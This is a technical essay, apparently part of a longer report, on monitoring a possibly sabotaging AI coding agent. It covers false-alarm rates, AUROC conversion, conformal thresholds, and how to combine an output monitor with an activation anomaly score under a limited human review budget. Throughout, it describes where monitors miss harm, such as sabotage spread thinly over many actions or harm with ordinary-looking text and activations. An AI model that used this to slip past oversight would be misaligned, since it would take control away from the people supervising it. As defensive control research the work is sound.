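false alarms = N(1 − π)f

The company has 100,000 actions to monitor, of which 0.01%, or 10, are harmful. With a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags five harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. About 0.5% of the flagged actions are harmful, so the reviewer reads about 200 actions for each harmful one. If the reviewer picked actions at random, they would have to read about 50 times as many.

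A higher detection rate changes this share only a little. If the monitor caught all ten harmful actions, they would make up 1% of the flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching five would raise the share to almost 5%. For half the flagged actions to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000.

Computer security had this problem long before AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network that records a million events a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one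 in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. Those detectors monitor computer systems rather than a model's activations, but they also look for rare harmful activity among varied honest activity.

Test data can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because they usually contain far more harmful cases than a company would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of the others. Half the test sessions were hijacked, so about 80% of its flags were right. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its flags would be right, with about 12 false alarms for each correct flag.

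The result also depends on which harmless sessions the monitor checks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those the benchmark classes as hard. If the company measures the false-alarm rate on easy trusted tasks, it may therefore greatly underestimate the rate on the agent's difficult work.

### What an AUROC means for a small review budget

AUROC averages a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds, but the company uses only one, near the top of the ranking. Converting an AUROC into a detection rate at that threshold requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores of harmless and harmful actions are each normally distributed, with the same variance.

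Put the harmless scores on a scale where their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and let δ be the mean of the harmful scores. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. To get a false-alarm rate of f, the company sets the threshold at t = Φ⁻¹(1 − f), which is 2.33 for a rate of 1%. The share of harmful scores above the threshold is

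d = Φ(δ − t) = Φ[√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)]

For an AUROC of 0.95, δ is also 2.33. The average harmful action is then exactly at the threshold, and the monitor catches half of them. Other values give:

| AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.816 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.741 | 8% | 1% |

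The last two rows use the mean AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on the Mistral and Llama test models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, on average, a detector with an AUROC of 0.816 would catch one or two of the company's ten harmful actions, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.741 would catch fewer than one.

These two rows should be read with caution because the formula applies to a single set of scores, while both AUROCs are averages over several tasks. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 1 on half its tasks and 0.5 on the other half. Its mean AUROC is 0.75, and the formula converts that to a detection rate of about 8.5%. Its actual detection rate is about 50%, because it catches everything on half the tasks and 1% on the rest. Llama's results were closer to this pattern than to an AUROC of 0.741 on every task.

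The assumption of equal variance matters even more. If the harmful scores have a standard deviation of s instead of 1, the detection rate is

d = Φ{[√(1 + s²) Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − t]/s}

With an AUROC of 0.816 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor detects 44% of harmful actions if their scores are spread twice as widely as those of harmless actions, but only 0.4% if they are spread half as widely. The company needs examples of harmful actions to find out which case is closer to its own.

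Measured results vary in the same way. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested several probes at fixed thresholds. A probe for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.945 and caught 50% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, close to the 47% that the equal-variance formula gives. A probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request caught 72% at a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, while the formula gives 52%.

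A monitor with a higher AUROC can be the worse choice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two predictive models on a hypothetical million cases a month, 10,000 of them positive. With 20,000 reviews, the model with an AUROC of 0.770 finds 1,351 positive cases and the one with 0.747 finds 1,287. With 5,000 reviews, the first model finds 562 and the second finds 603. The software company should therefore compare monitors by their detection rates at a false-alarm rate its reviewers can handle.

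### Setting the threshold by rank

The company can control the false-alarm rate without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. It holds back n trusted actions from the fitting and scores them. For each new action x, it then calculates

p(x) = (1 + number of held-back actions that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Statisticians call this a *conformal p-value*. With 999 held-back actions, a new action has a p-value of 1% or less if at most nine of them score at least as high. If the new action is harmless and comes from the same distribution as the held-back ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. Flagging every action with a p-value of 1% or less therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

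That guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 999 actions that the company might have held back. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one such set. For any one set of n held-back actions, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the target rate, rounded down. With n = 999 and a target of 1%, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%, in which case the reviewer would get at least 1,500 flags instead of 1,000. The relative uncertainty in the true rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(n × target rate), so low targets need many more held-back actions.

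For more certainty, the company can set the threshold at the highest held-back score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all n held-back scores happened to miss the top α of the distribution, which has a chance of (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep this chance below 5%, n must be at least

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. But a threshold based on so few cases is usually stricter than necessary. On average, only one harmless action in 300, or about 0.33%, exceeds the highest of 299 scores. With an AUROC of 0.95 and equal variances, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.33% lowers the detection rate from 50% to about 35%. A larger sample lets the company use a lower-ranked score as the threshold and get closer to a 1% false-alarm rate with the same confidence.

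The held-back cases must also be independent. Thousands of actions from a few tasks may provide little more information than one action from each task. In one test of an agent on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold. Even a false-alarm rate of 10% would have required 29 templates, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor flagged nothing.

Keenan and colleagues also mention a threshold that adapts to the scores of recent actions. The company could always flag the highest-scoring 1%, which would keep the number of reviews steady. But if the agent began to misbehave often, the threshold would rise, and some harmful actions that would have exceeded the old threshold would take effect unreviewed.

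If the company can wait for a whole batch, it can also control the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m actions from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k actions. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the average share of false flags at or below α, counting a batch with no flags as zero.

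This procedure works poorly when harm is very rare. Suppose the company allows half the flags to be false. With 999 held-back actions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing in a batch of 100,000 unless at least 200 actions score higher than every held-back one. Ten harmful actions alone could not reach that number. Flagging only the most unusual action would require about 200,000 held-back ones. The company can tolerate a much higher share of false flags than 50%, so setting a threshold that fits the review budget makes more sense.

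### Many actions in one episode

The false-alarm rate per action can be misleading when the agent takes many actions on one task. Suppose the company's 100,000 actions come from 200 episodes of 500 actions each. If each harmless action has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a harmless episode is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

The reviewer still gets about 1,000 flags, but they affect nearly every task, with an average of five per episode. This may be acceptable if the reviewer only reads the flagged action, but it is much worse if each flag pauses the agent or requires the reviewer to read the whole episode.

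To flag only 1% of harmless episodes, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 50,000 per action. The lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this takes about 50,000 held-back actions. For 95% confidence, the formula above gives about 150,000. With an AUROC of 0.95 and equal variances, the stricter threshold also lowers the chance of detecting a single harmful action from 50% to about 4%. With an AUROC of 0.999, the chance is still only about 60%.

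Actions in an episode are unlikely to be independent. If an unfamiliar library makes one action look unusual, the next 20 may look unusual too. Gao shows that without independence, if the false-alarm rate is p per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of n actions can be anywhere from p to np, up to 100%. At the company, the same rate per action could mean 1,000 false alarms spread over all 200 episodes or filling just two of them.

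The company can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole episodes instead of single actions. It takes the highest action score from each held-back episode, ranks these scores, and uses the ranking to set the threshold. This method allows for any correlation within an episode, and 299 harmless episodes are enough to keep the false-alarm rate below 1% per episode with 95% confidence. The method does not reduce the data needed, since 299 episodes of 500 actions contain about 150,000 actions, and the company has to trust every one of them.

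Counting false alarms per case rather than per attempt is stricter and can greatly reduce detection, as a test by Gao illustrates. An agent attempted each task ten times, and a probe predicted whether it would follow instructions planted in the data it read. Across single attempts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.922. Gao then set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, counting a case as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts exceeded the threshold. The probe caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence, but the AUROC did not indicate such a poor result.

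Taking the highest score also misses harm that is spread over many slightly unusual actions, such as the coding agent's unused setting, later function and routine update. Adding up the scores could detect this. Suppose sabotage raises each of the 500 scores in an episode by 0.2 standard deviations. No single action stands out, but if the scores are independent, their total is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for honest episodes. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.05, the total is only 0.9 standard deviations above that average, because the totals of honest episodes then vary much more.

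Fisher's method, a standard way to combine evidence, adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues found that it fails with conformal p-values even if the actions are independent, because all the p-values depend on the same held-back cases. With three times as many new cases as held-back ones, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a 20.5% rate. A large held-back set nearly removes this error, but not the error from correlated actions. The company should therefore compare the total for a new episode with the totals for whole trusted episodes of similar length.

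### When the agent's work changes

All these thresholds depend on new harmless actions resembling the held-back ones. If a new library raised the scores of harmless actions by half a standard deviation, a false-alarm rate of 1% would become 3.4%, assuming normally distributed scores, and the reviewer would get about 3,400 flags.

Such shifts occur even within one benchmark. In Gao's test with ten attempts, a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% of those from new tasks. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of a rate that high would have been only about 0.2%.

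Abbasi and colleagues tested larger changes by training detectors on four kinds of work and testing them on a fifth, which used tools absent from the training data. The false-alarm rate of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 rose from 12–32%, depending on the kind of work, to 50–72%. They then used 200 unlabeled new sessions to reset each detector's threshold so that it flagged its original share of sessions. This lowered the first detector's false-alarm rate to 22–31%. But when they assumed that 2% of the new sessions were hijacked, another detector caught only 12–27% of the hijacked sessions after the same adjustment.

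The company needs labels to do better, and its reviewer already produces some. But if the only actions it adds to the held-back set are flagged ones that the reviewer cleared, the set will fill up with unusually high scores and the threshold will rise. The company should therefore also have the reviewer check a random sample of unflagged actions. Harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly clears are especially damaging, because ten of them with very high scores could be the top ten of 999 scores, and similar harmful actions would then often pass.

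### What can follow a flag

The false-alarm rate the company can accept depends on what happens to a flagged action. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that its best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper concluded that the probe could not work alone if false alarms directly affected users, but that higher false-alarm rates would be acceptable if a flag only led to further analysis.

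The most cautious response is to hold the action until the trusted reviewer has examined it. If each review takes five minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours, which delays the agent's work. The company could reduce the delay by holding only actions that are hard to undo, such as deployments and deletions, and reviewing the rest afterwards.

The company could also discard the flagged action and have a weaker trusted model write a replacement. This uses no reviews, and it stops a harmful action even if nobody could have recognised the harm. However, the weaker model also replaces about 1,000 honest actions, some of which it will do badly. The company also doesn't learn whether the agent was misbehaving, and the agent can try again later in the episode.

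Another option is to have the engineer who requested the work review flagged actions. The engineer knows whether a change to the deployment script is part of fixing a payment test, which an outside reviewer might have to work out. But with five false alarms in a typical 500-action episode, engineers may soon approve changes without reading them.

Stopping the agent and retraining it, the response ARC originally had in mind, is too disruptive for an unconfirmed flag. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the company would stop the agent about once every 100 actions. It could reserve this response for harm the reviewer has confirmed. Retraining would also require a new trusted set and a new threshold.

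Even a fairly accurate warning can make things worse if the response is badly chosen. Gao cites research in which a model predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on its predictions could make the agents less successful. The company should therefore measure how each response affects honest work as well as how much harm it stops.

### The reviewer's own detection rate

When the reviewer makes the final decision, a harmful action has to pass two tests before anyone stops it. The monitor has to flag it, and the reviewer has to recognise the harm. If r is the share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer recognises, then

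harmful actions stopped = Nπdr

With a detection rate of 50% and a recognition rate of 60%, the company stops three of its ten harmful actions. It uses about 335 reviews for each one it stops. Raising the recognition rate from 60% to 90% would stop as many harmful actions as raising the detection rate from 50% to 75%, and might be easier.

The reviewer also rejects some honest work by mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless actions that the monitor flags, it makes 20 wrong rejections and three correct ones. Most rejections would still be of honest work, so the company could not treat a single rejection as proof that the agent is misbehaving.

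An anomaly score makes the reviewer's task harder because it comes without a reason for the flag. Suppose the activations behind the agent's four-line change have a Mahalanobis distance far above the threshold. The four lines appear to repair the test, and the reviewer can't tell from the score which line, file or kind of harm to look for.

Along with the score, the company could show the reviewer the most similar trusted actions, any features that were active for the first time, or earlier flagged actions with similar loss traces. These clues might direct attention to the right part of the change, but an unfamiliar feature could just as well come from a new file format. If the reviewer still cannot decide, the company could use the trusted model's replacement for the action, which does not require anyone to find the harm.

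Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when almost every flag is false. Axelsson believed, though he did not measure it, that this would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. The company can measure the effect by secretly adding known harmful actions to the flags, in a test copy of its code, and counting how many the reviewer recognises. This uses some of the review budget, and the result applies only to harm that resembles the planted examples.

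Even a low rate of confirming harmful actions can be useful against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, because the company can stop the agent after the first confirmed case, before it does further damage. Suppose the monitor flags 50% of harmful actions and the reviewer recognises 60% of those flagged, so that each harmful action has an independent 30% chance of being confirmed. The chance of confirming at least one of ten is then 97%. If the monitor flags only 8%, it is 39%. This does not help if the first harmful action causes lasting damage, or if the monitor and reviewer miss all ten for the same reason.

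The recognition rate must also be measured on the harmful actions that the monitor flags. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) addresses a similar problem in breast screening, where software filters the scans that radiologists read. Its estimates of their combined performance require the correlation between the software's and the radiologists' judgements, measured separately for patients with and without disease.

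Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of obvious harm and 30% of subtle harm, and the company's ten harmful actions are split evenly between the two. The average recognition rate is 60%, but the reviewer stops an average of 4.5 actions if the monitor flags the five obvious ones and only 1.5 if it flags the five subtle ones. The lower rate is probably the relevant one, because the company would use an anomaly detector mainly to find harm that looks innocent in the agent's text.

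## When an anomaly score improves on an output monitor

The output monitor alone produces enough flags to use all 1,000 of the software company's reviews, so every review given to an anomaly score displaces one of the output monitor's flags. The anomaly score's flags therefore have to be more useful to review than the ones they displace, which is possible even if the score isn't the better monitor overall.

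### The next flag

Suppose the output monitor catches 60% of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which uses the whole review budget, and 52% at 0.5%, which uses half. The 500 actions it ranks as most suspicious then include an average of 5.2 of the ten harmful ones, or about one in 96. The next 500 include only 0.8, or one in 625. If the company uses the anomaly score to choose the second 500 reviews instead, it catches more harmful actions only if more than one in 625 of those reviews finds one.

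The company should generally move reviews from the output monitor to the anomaly score as long as the score's next flag is more likely to be harmful than the monitor's, and stop when the two are equally likely. If some harmful actions do more damage than others, or the reviewer recognises some more easily, the company should instead compare how much damage each review is expected to prevent.

The rule works because flags usually become less valuable further down a monitor's list. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that for the best possible monitor, allowing one more false alarm never adds more detection than allowing the previous one did. A real monitor can break this pattern. For example, if the output monitor gives one kind of sabotage a middling score, a block of flags halfway down its list could contain more harmful actions than the block above it. The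 company can check this by counting the harmful actions in successive blocks of flags on test data.

An anomaly flag adds nothing if the output monitor has already sent the same action to review, so an anomaly score's usefulness depends on its detection rate among the harmful actions that the output monitor misses. Suppose one score flags five of ten harmful actions, and the output monitor flags the same five. If a second score flags only one of the ten, but the output monitor misses that one, then only the second score is useful.

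### Break-even for half the budget

With 500 reviews, the output monitor misses 48% of harmful actions. Moving the other 500 reviews to the anomaly score lowers the output monitor's detection rate by eight percentage points. To improve on using the output monitor alone, the anomaly score therefore has to catch more than 8/48, or about 17%, of the missed actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This requires an AUROC of about 0.87 on the missed actions if the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, as in the earlier conversion.

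Both mean AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on the "quirky" models are below this bar. An anomaly score that matched the higher of the two, 0.816, on the missed actions would catch about 10% of them, so the company would catch about 0.5 additional harmful actions for every 0.8 it no longer caught. The bar may be even harder to reach than these averages suggest, because they cover all the anomalies in the tests, not only the ones an output monitor would miss.

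The reviewer's ability to recognise harm also matters. Let d₁ be the output monitor's detection rate with the full budget and d₀ its rate with the reduced one. Let a be the share of the missed actions that the anomaly score catches, and let r_O and r_A be the shares of harmful output flags and harmful anomaly flags that the reviewer recognises. The change pays if

(1 − d₀) a r_A > (d₁ − d₀) r_O

If the reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful actions flagged by the output monitor but only 50% of those flagged by the anomaly score, the anomaly score has to catch 30% of the missed actions, which takes an AUROC of about 0.93. The 90% should be the recognition rate for the output flags that the company gives up. These are the output monitor's least confident flags, so the reviewer may find them harder to judge than the rest, which would lower the required AUROC somewhat.

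Moving fewer reviews is easier to justify. Leaving the reviewer aside again, suppose the company moves only 100 reviews to an anomaly score with an AUROC of 0.87 on the missed actions. The output monitor then catches at most 0.16 fewer harmful actions on average, assuming flags lower on its list are less likely to be harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the anomaly score catches about 7% of the missed actions. There are at least four of these, so it catches at least about 0.28 on average. A score that only breaks even with half the review budget can therefore increase the total caught when given a tenth of it.

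This result depends on the normal model, in which the actions with the highest scores are always the most likely to be harmful. If a coding agent's highest anomaly scores came from honest work with a new library, the first 100 reviews might find nothing harmful.

### Weak output monitors and shared blind spots

The break-even point depends on how good the output monitor is. The table applies the same calculation to a weak, a middling and a strong output monitor. The last column assumes the reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful cases that the output monitor flags and 50% of those that the anomaly detector flags.

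| Output monitor's detection with 1,000 reviews | With 500 reviews | Share of missed actions the anomaly score must catch | AUROC needed on missed actions | AUROC needed with unequal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 52% | 17% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 85% | 33% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The weak output monitor loses as much detection as the middling one, but it misses many more harmful actions that the anomaly score could find. The strong one loses less detection but misses very few harmful actions. If the company can replace a weak output monitor with a strong one, the anomaly score may no longer be useful.

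In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) studies a tool that describes activations in English. He argues that a monitor of a model's internals can beat a monitor of its transcript only on questions that even an ideal reader could not answer from the transcript. In practice, a weak output monitor also misses harm that a better programmer would see in the agent's code, so an anomaly score could help there too.

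But harmful actions that look innocent in the text may also have ordinary activations. Suppose an anomaly score catches 40% of all harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. If it also caught 40% of the harmful actions that the output monitor misses, it would easily pass the 17% bar. If it instead caught 70% of those that the output monitor catches, it could catch only 7.5% of the rest, and giving it half the budget would reduce the total caught. An overall AUROC of 0.95 is consistent with either case.

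Several monitors together can miss harm that stays within the normal range of everything they measure. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested a set of detectors on simulated payments by AI agents. The detectors checked prices, spending patterns, duplicate charges and several other signals, but did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. They flagged only 3% of the sessions in which a genuine seller overcharged by 15–70%, because honest prices also varied that much. Srivastava and Paul work for the company behind the detectors, and they had only about 30 cases of each kind, so the exact rates are uncertain. None of the detectors used activations.

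### Combining the scores

So far the company has split its reviews between two lists, which is roughly the same as reviewing every action that either monitor flags, with each monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The company could instead review only the actions that both monitors flag, or add the two scores and review the actions with the highest totals.

If a session is flagged whenever either monitor flags it, the false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two monitors' rates, as *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes for medical tests. Two monitors with false-alarm rates of 0.5% each therefore stay within the company's budget, however much their false alarms overlap. With more monitors, the rates add up quickly. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest sessions, together flagged 47%, so they set their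 threshold on the combined score.

The detection rate of the both rule is at least the sum of the two separate detection rates minus 1. If the monitors' errors are independent, the rule's detection and false-alarm rates are the products of the separate rates. Two monitors with false-alarm rates of 4% and 25% would then have a combined rate of 1%. If the same honest actions set off both monitors, the combined rate could be as high as 4%, or about 4,000 reviews. The company can measure this overlap on trusted actions before it uses the rule.

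*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends the either rule when monitors miss different cases and the both rule when they raise different false alarms. The advice is sensible, but the paper's experiment is little evidence for it. The experiment combined a monitor based on a model's internal features with a hand-written rule about sentences containing a repeated name, and the pair caught every case without false alarms. However, the hand-written rule had no false alarms by design, and the pair could have caught every case only if that rule did so by itself.

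An example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the two scores are independent among both harmless and harmful actions, and each is normally distributed among harmless actions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful actions raise the output monitor's mean score to 2.6, which gives detection rates close to the 60% and 52% above. The table shows the detection rate at a total false-alarm rate of 1% for a useful anomaly score (AUROC 0.90) and a useless one.

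| Rule | Detection with a useful anomaly score | Detection with a useless one |
|---|---|---|
| Output monitor alone | 61% | 61% |
| Either flags, each at 0.5% false alarms | 62% | 51% |
| Both flag, output monitor at 4% and anomaly score at 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Sum with equal weights | 79% | 31% |
| Sum with the anomaly score at a quarter of the output monitor's weight | 74% | 58% |
| Best possible rule | 80% | 61% |

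Adding the scores works much better than splitting the reviews because it catches actions that are fairly suspicious on both scores. An action that scores 2.0 on each is missed under the either rule, where both thresholds are about 2.58. Under the equally weighted sum, the same action is well above the threshold, because honest actions rarely score that high on both.

Equal weights are risky, though, because a useless anomaly score would halve the detection rate. Giving the anomaly score a quarter of the weight sacrifices some of the possible gain, but lowers the detection rate by only three points if the score is useless. A company that knows little about its anomaly score could reasonably start with a quarter.

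Correlation between the scores removes much of this gain. If the correlation is 0.5 among both harmless and harmful actions, the best weighted sum catches 63%, down from 80%. The sum with equal weights catches 59%, slightly less than the output monitor alone. The company can measure the correlation among harmless actions from its ordinary records, but it needs examples of harmful actions to measure the correlation among those.

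A sum also requires comparable scales. McKenzie and colleagues, who found that averaging a probe's score with a text monitor's could beat either alone, note that averaging assumes comparable scales and complementary information. Their probe had learned from labelled examples, however. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a sum for agents that needs no labelled failures. At each step, it measures

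z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here h is the list of d activations just before the agent acts, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over successful runs. Dividing by √d keeps z near 1 for an ordinary step. The monitor takes a weighted sum of this distance, tool errors, and the distance of the run's text from trusted text. It sets the threshold by ranking this sum against the sums for successful runs, but the weights still amount to a guess about what failures look like.

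### The best rule and what it requires

The best possible rule in the table ranks actions by their *likelihood ratio*:

Λ(s_O, s_A) = P(s_O, s_A | harmful) / P(s_O, s_A | harmless)

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a given pair of output score s_O and anomaly score s_A occurs among harmful actions than among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule based on the same two scores has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate than flagging the actions with the highest ratios. For the independent normal scores in the example, the ratio ranks actions in the same order as a weighted sum of the two scores, where each weight is how much higher that score's mean is for harmful actions.

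The best rule can be very different when the monitors are not independent. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) applies the lemma to detectors that output only yes or no. In one example, a flag from detector 1 alone is 3.75 times as common among positive cases as among negative ones. If detector 2 also flags the case, the ratio falls to 3.25, even though detector 2 is slightly better than chance by itself. When detector 1 has flagged a case, the best rule therefore treats a flag from detector 2 as evidence that the case is negative.

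Something similar could happen at the software company. If new libraries cause both strange-looking code and unusual activations, an anomaly flag might be a reason to discount a high score from the output monitor. A weighted sum of the two scores with positive weights would instead rank the action as more suspicious.

Barreno and colleagues estimate the ratios by running the detectors on labelled cases and counting how often each combination of outputs occurs. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* uses logistic regression, which finds the score weights that best predict the labels. Both methods need labelled cases of harm, and the company wanted an anomaly detector because it had no reliable labelled cases. It could stage some sabotage and fit the weights to that, but the combined monitor would then be tuned to the staged sabotage and might give too little weight to an anomaly score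 that worked better on new kinds of harm.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't help when the kind of harm is unknown. *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) explains that the lemma does not extend to hypotheses with unknown parameters, because the best test generally depends on the parameters' values. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) notes, in discussing searches for unknown particles, that no single classifier is the most powerful against every alternative.

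An anomaly detector avoids the problem by relying on an assumption about harm, often an unstated one. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that there are infinitely many ways to set aside 5% of normal cases as outliers. One is to flag the cases in the least crowded regions, which *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) shows is the most powerful choice if anomalies are spread evenly over all possible values. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), many classic detectors implicitly assume this even spread.

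Sabotage that reuses the agent's ordinary skills would instead lie close to honest work, where such a detector assigns its lowest anomaly scores. The assumption may still be a reasonable starting point when nothing better is known, but it gives the company no reason to expect the anomaly score to be good at finding harm.

### Reserving some reviews

A weighted sum does little to catch harm that looks entirely innocent in the text. If the anomaly score has a quarter of the output monitor's weight, an action with an average output score needs an anomaly score almost ten standard deviations above the mean to reach review. If the company instead reserves 50 reviews for the highest anomaly scores, an action needs an anomaly score about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, whatever its output score.

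The company can treat these reviews as insurance against harmful actions that the output monitor cannot see. In the example at the start, reserving them means catching at most 0.08 fewer harmful actions per 100,000 actions. Suppose that the agent occasionally takes a group of 20 harmful actions that the output monitor cannot see. With an AUROC of 0.88 on such actions, the anomaly score would catch about one of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Reserving the reviews would then increase the total number of harmful actions caught if such a group occurred more than once in about 12 batches of 100,000 actions. With an AUROC of 0.96, the score would catch about four, and once in 50 batches would be enough. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the harm. If the reviewer recognised only half as much of it as in the displaced output flags, such groups would have to occur twice as often.

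Finding even one such action could be worth more than stopping it, because the company could then search its records for similar actions and update the output monitor to look for them. If the output monitor chooses all the reviews, nobody examines the harmful actions it misses, so the company never gets this chance.

Insurers have a similar problem when they decide which claims to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most likely to be fraudulent, then updates the model with the results. The simulations suggest that the model may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigates. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with a higher chance of picking more suspicious ones, the model appeared to learn the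 pattern correctly.

The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year in addition to those it considers risky. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency uses the random audits to find new kinds of non-compliance and estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In the paper's simulations on past returns, auditing only the riskiest gave badly biased estimates of underpayment, and adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

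Random reviews would be much less productive at the software company, because harmful actions are far rarer than mistakes in tax returns. Fifty random reviews would have only a 0.5% chance of including one of the ten harmful actions. Random reviews are still useful for measuring false alarms and keeping the trusted set up to date, but to find unforeseen harm the company needs a way to improve the odds, and an anomaly score is one candidate.

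The company could also choose the reserved reviews by a lottery weighted by anomaly score. If it records each action's chance of selection, it can estimate the total number of harmful actions by counting each one it finds that had a 2% chance of selection as 50. Henderson and colleagues use this method because it gives unbiased estimates as long as every case has some chance of selection. The company's estimates would be very unstable, however, because they would be zero for most batches and very high for a few.

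### Testing whether the reviews pay

The company cannot settle the question by counting what the reviewer finds in ordinary use. Suppose one in 625 of the output monitor's last flags is harmful, and the anomaly score's flags are harmful twice as often. The company would need about 15,000 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. That would take about 300 batches at 50 reserved reviews per batch.

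The company therefore has to get the agent itself to take harmful actions in a test copy of the company's code, so that the activations are the agent's own. It should hold back some kinds of sabotage when building and adjusting both monitors, so that these can stand in for unforeseen misbehaviour. It can then count how many of the harmful actions missed by the output monitor the anomaly score catches with its share of the reviews.

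This takes more staged actions than an ordinary detection test because only the actions the output monitor misses count. If the monitor misses 20 and the anomaly score finds six of them, the score's detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%, so the result does not establish that the rate exceeds the 17% bar. If the score finds 30 of 100 missed actions, the interval is about 21% to 40%, which is entirely above the bar. With an output monitor that catches 52% of staged actions, getting 100 misses would take a little over 200 staged actions.

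Here too, the company should compare monitors at its actual review budget, because a higher area under the curve doesn't guarantee fewer false positives at a given detection rate. In *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease*, adding a sleep questionnaire to a smell test raised the area under the curve from 0.967 to 0.971, but it also raised the false-positive rate at 90% detection from 6.4% to 6.7%.

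The best rule can also change with the amount of harm and the burden of a false alarm. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) found this for combinations of tests for prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and heart disease. It assumed that the tests' errors were independent given the patient's condition, partly because manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy separately. Evaluations of anomaly detectors also leave out how errors overlap when they report an AUROC without showing which anomalies an output monitor would have caught. The company can measure that overlap only by running both monitors on the same actions.

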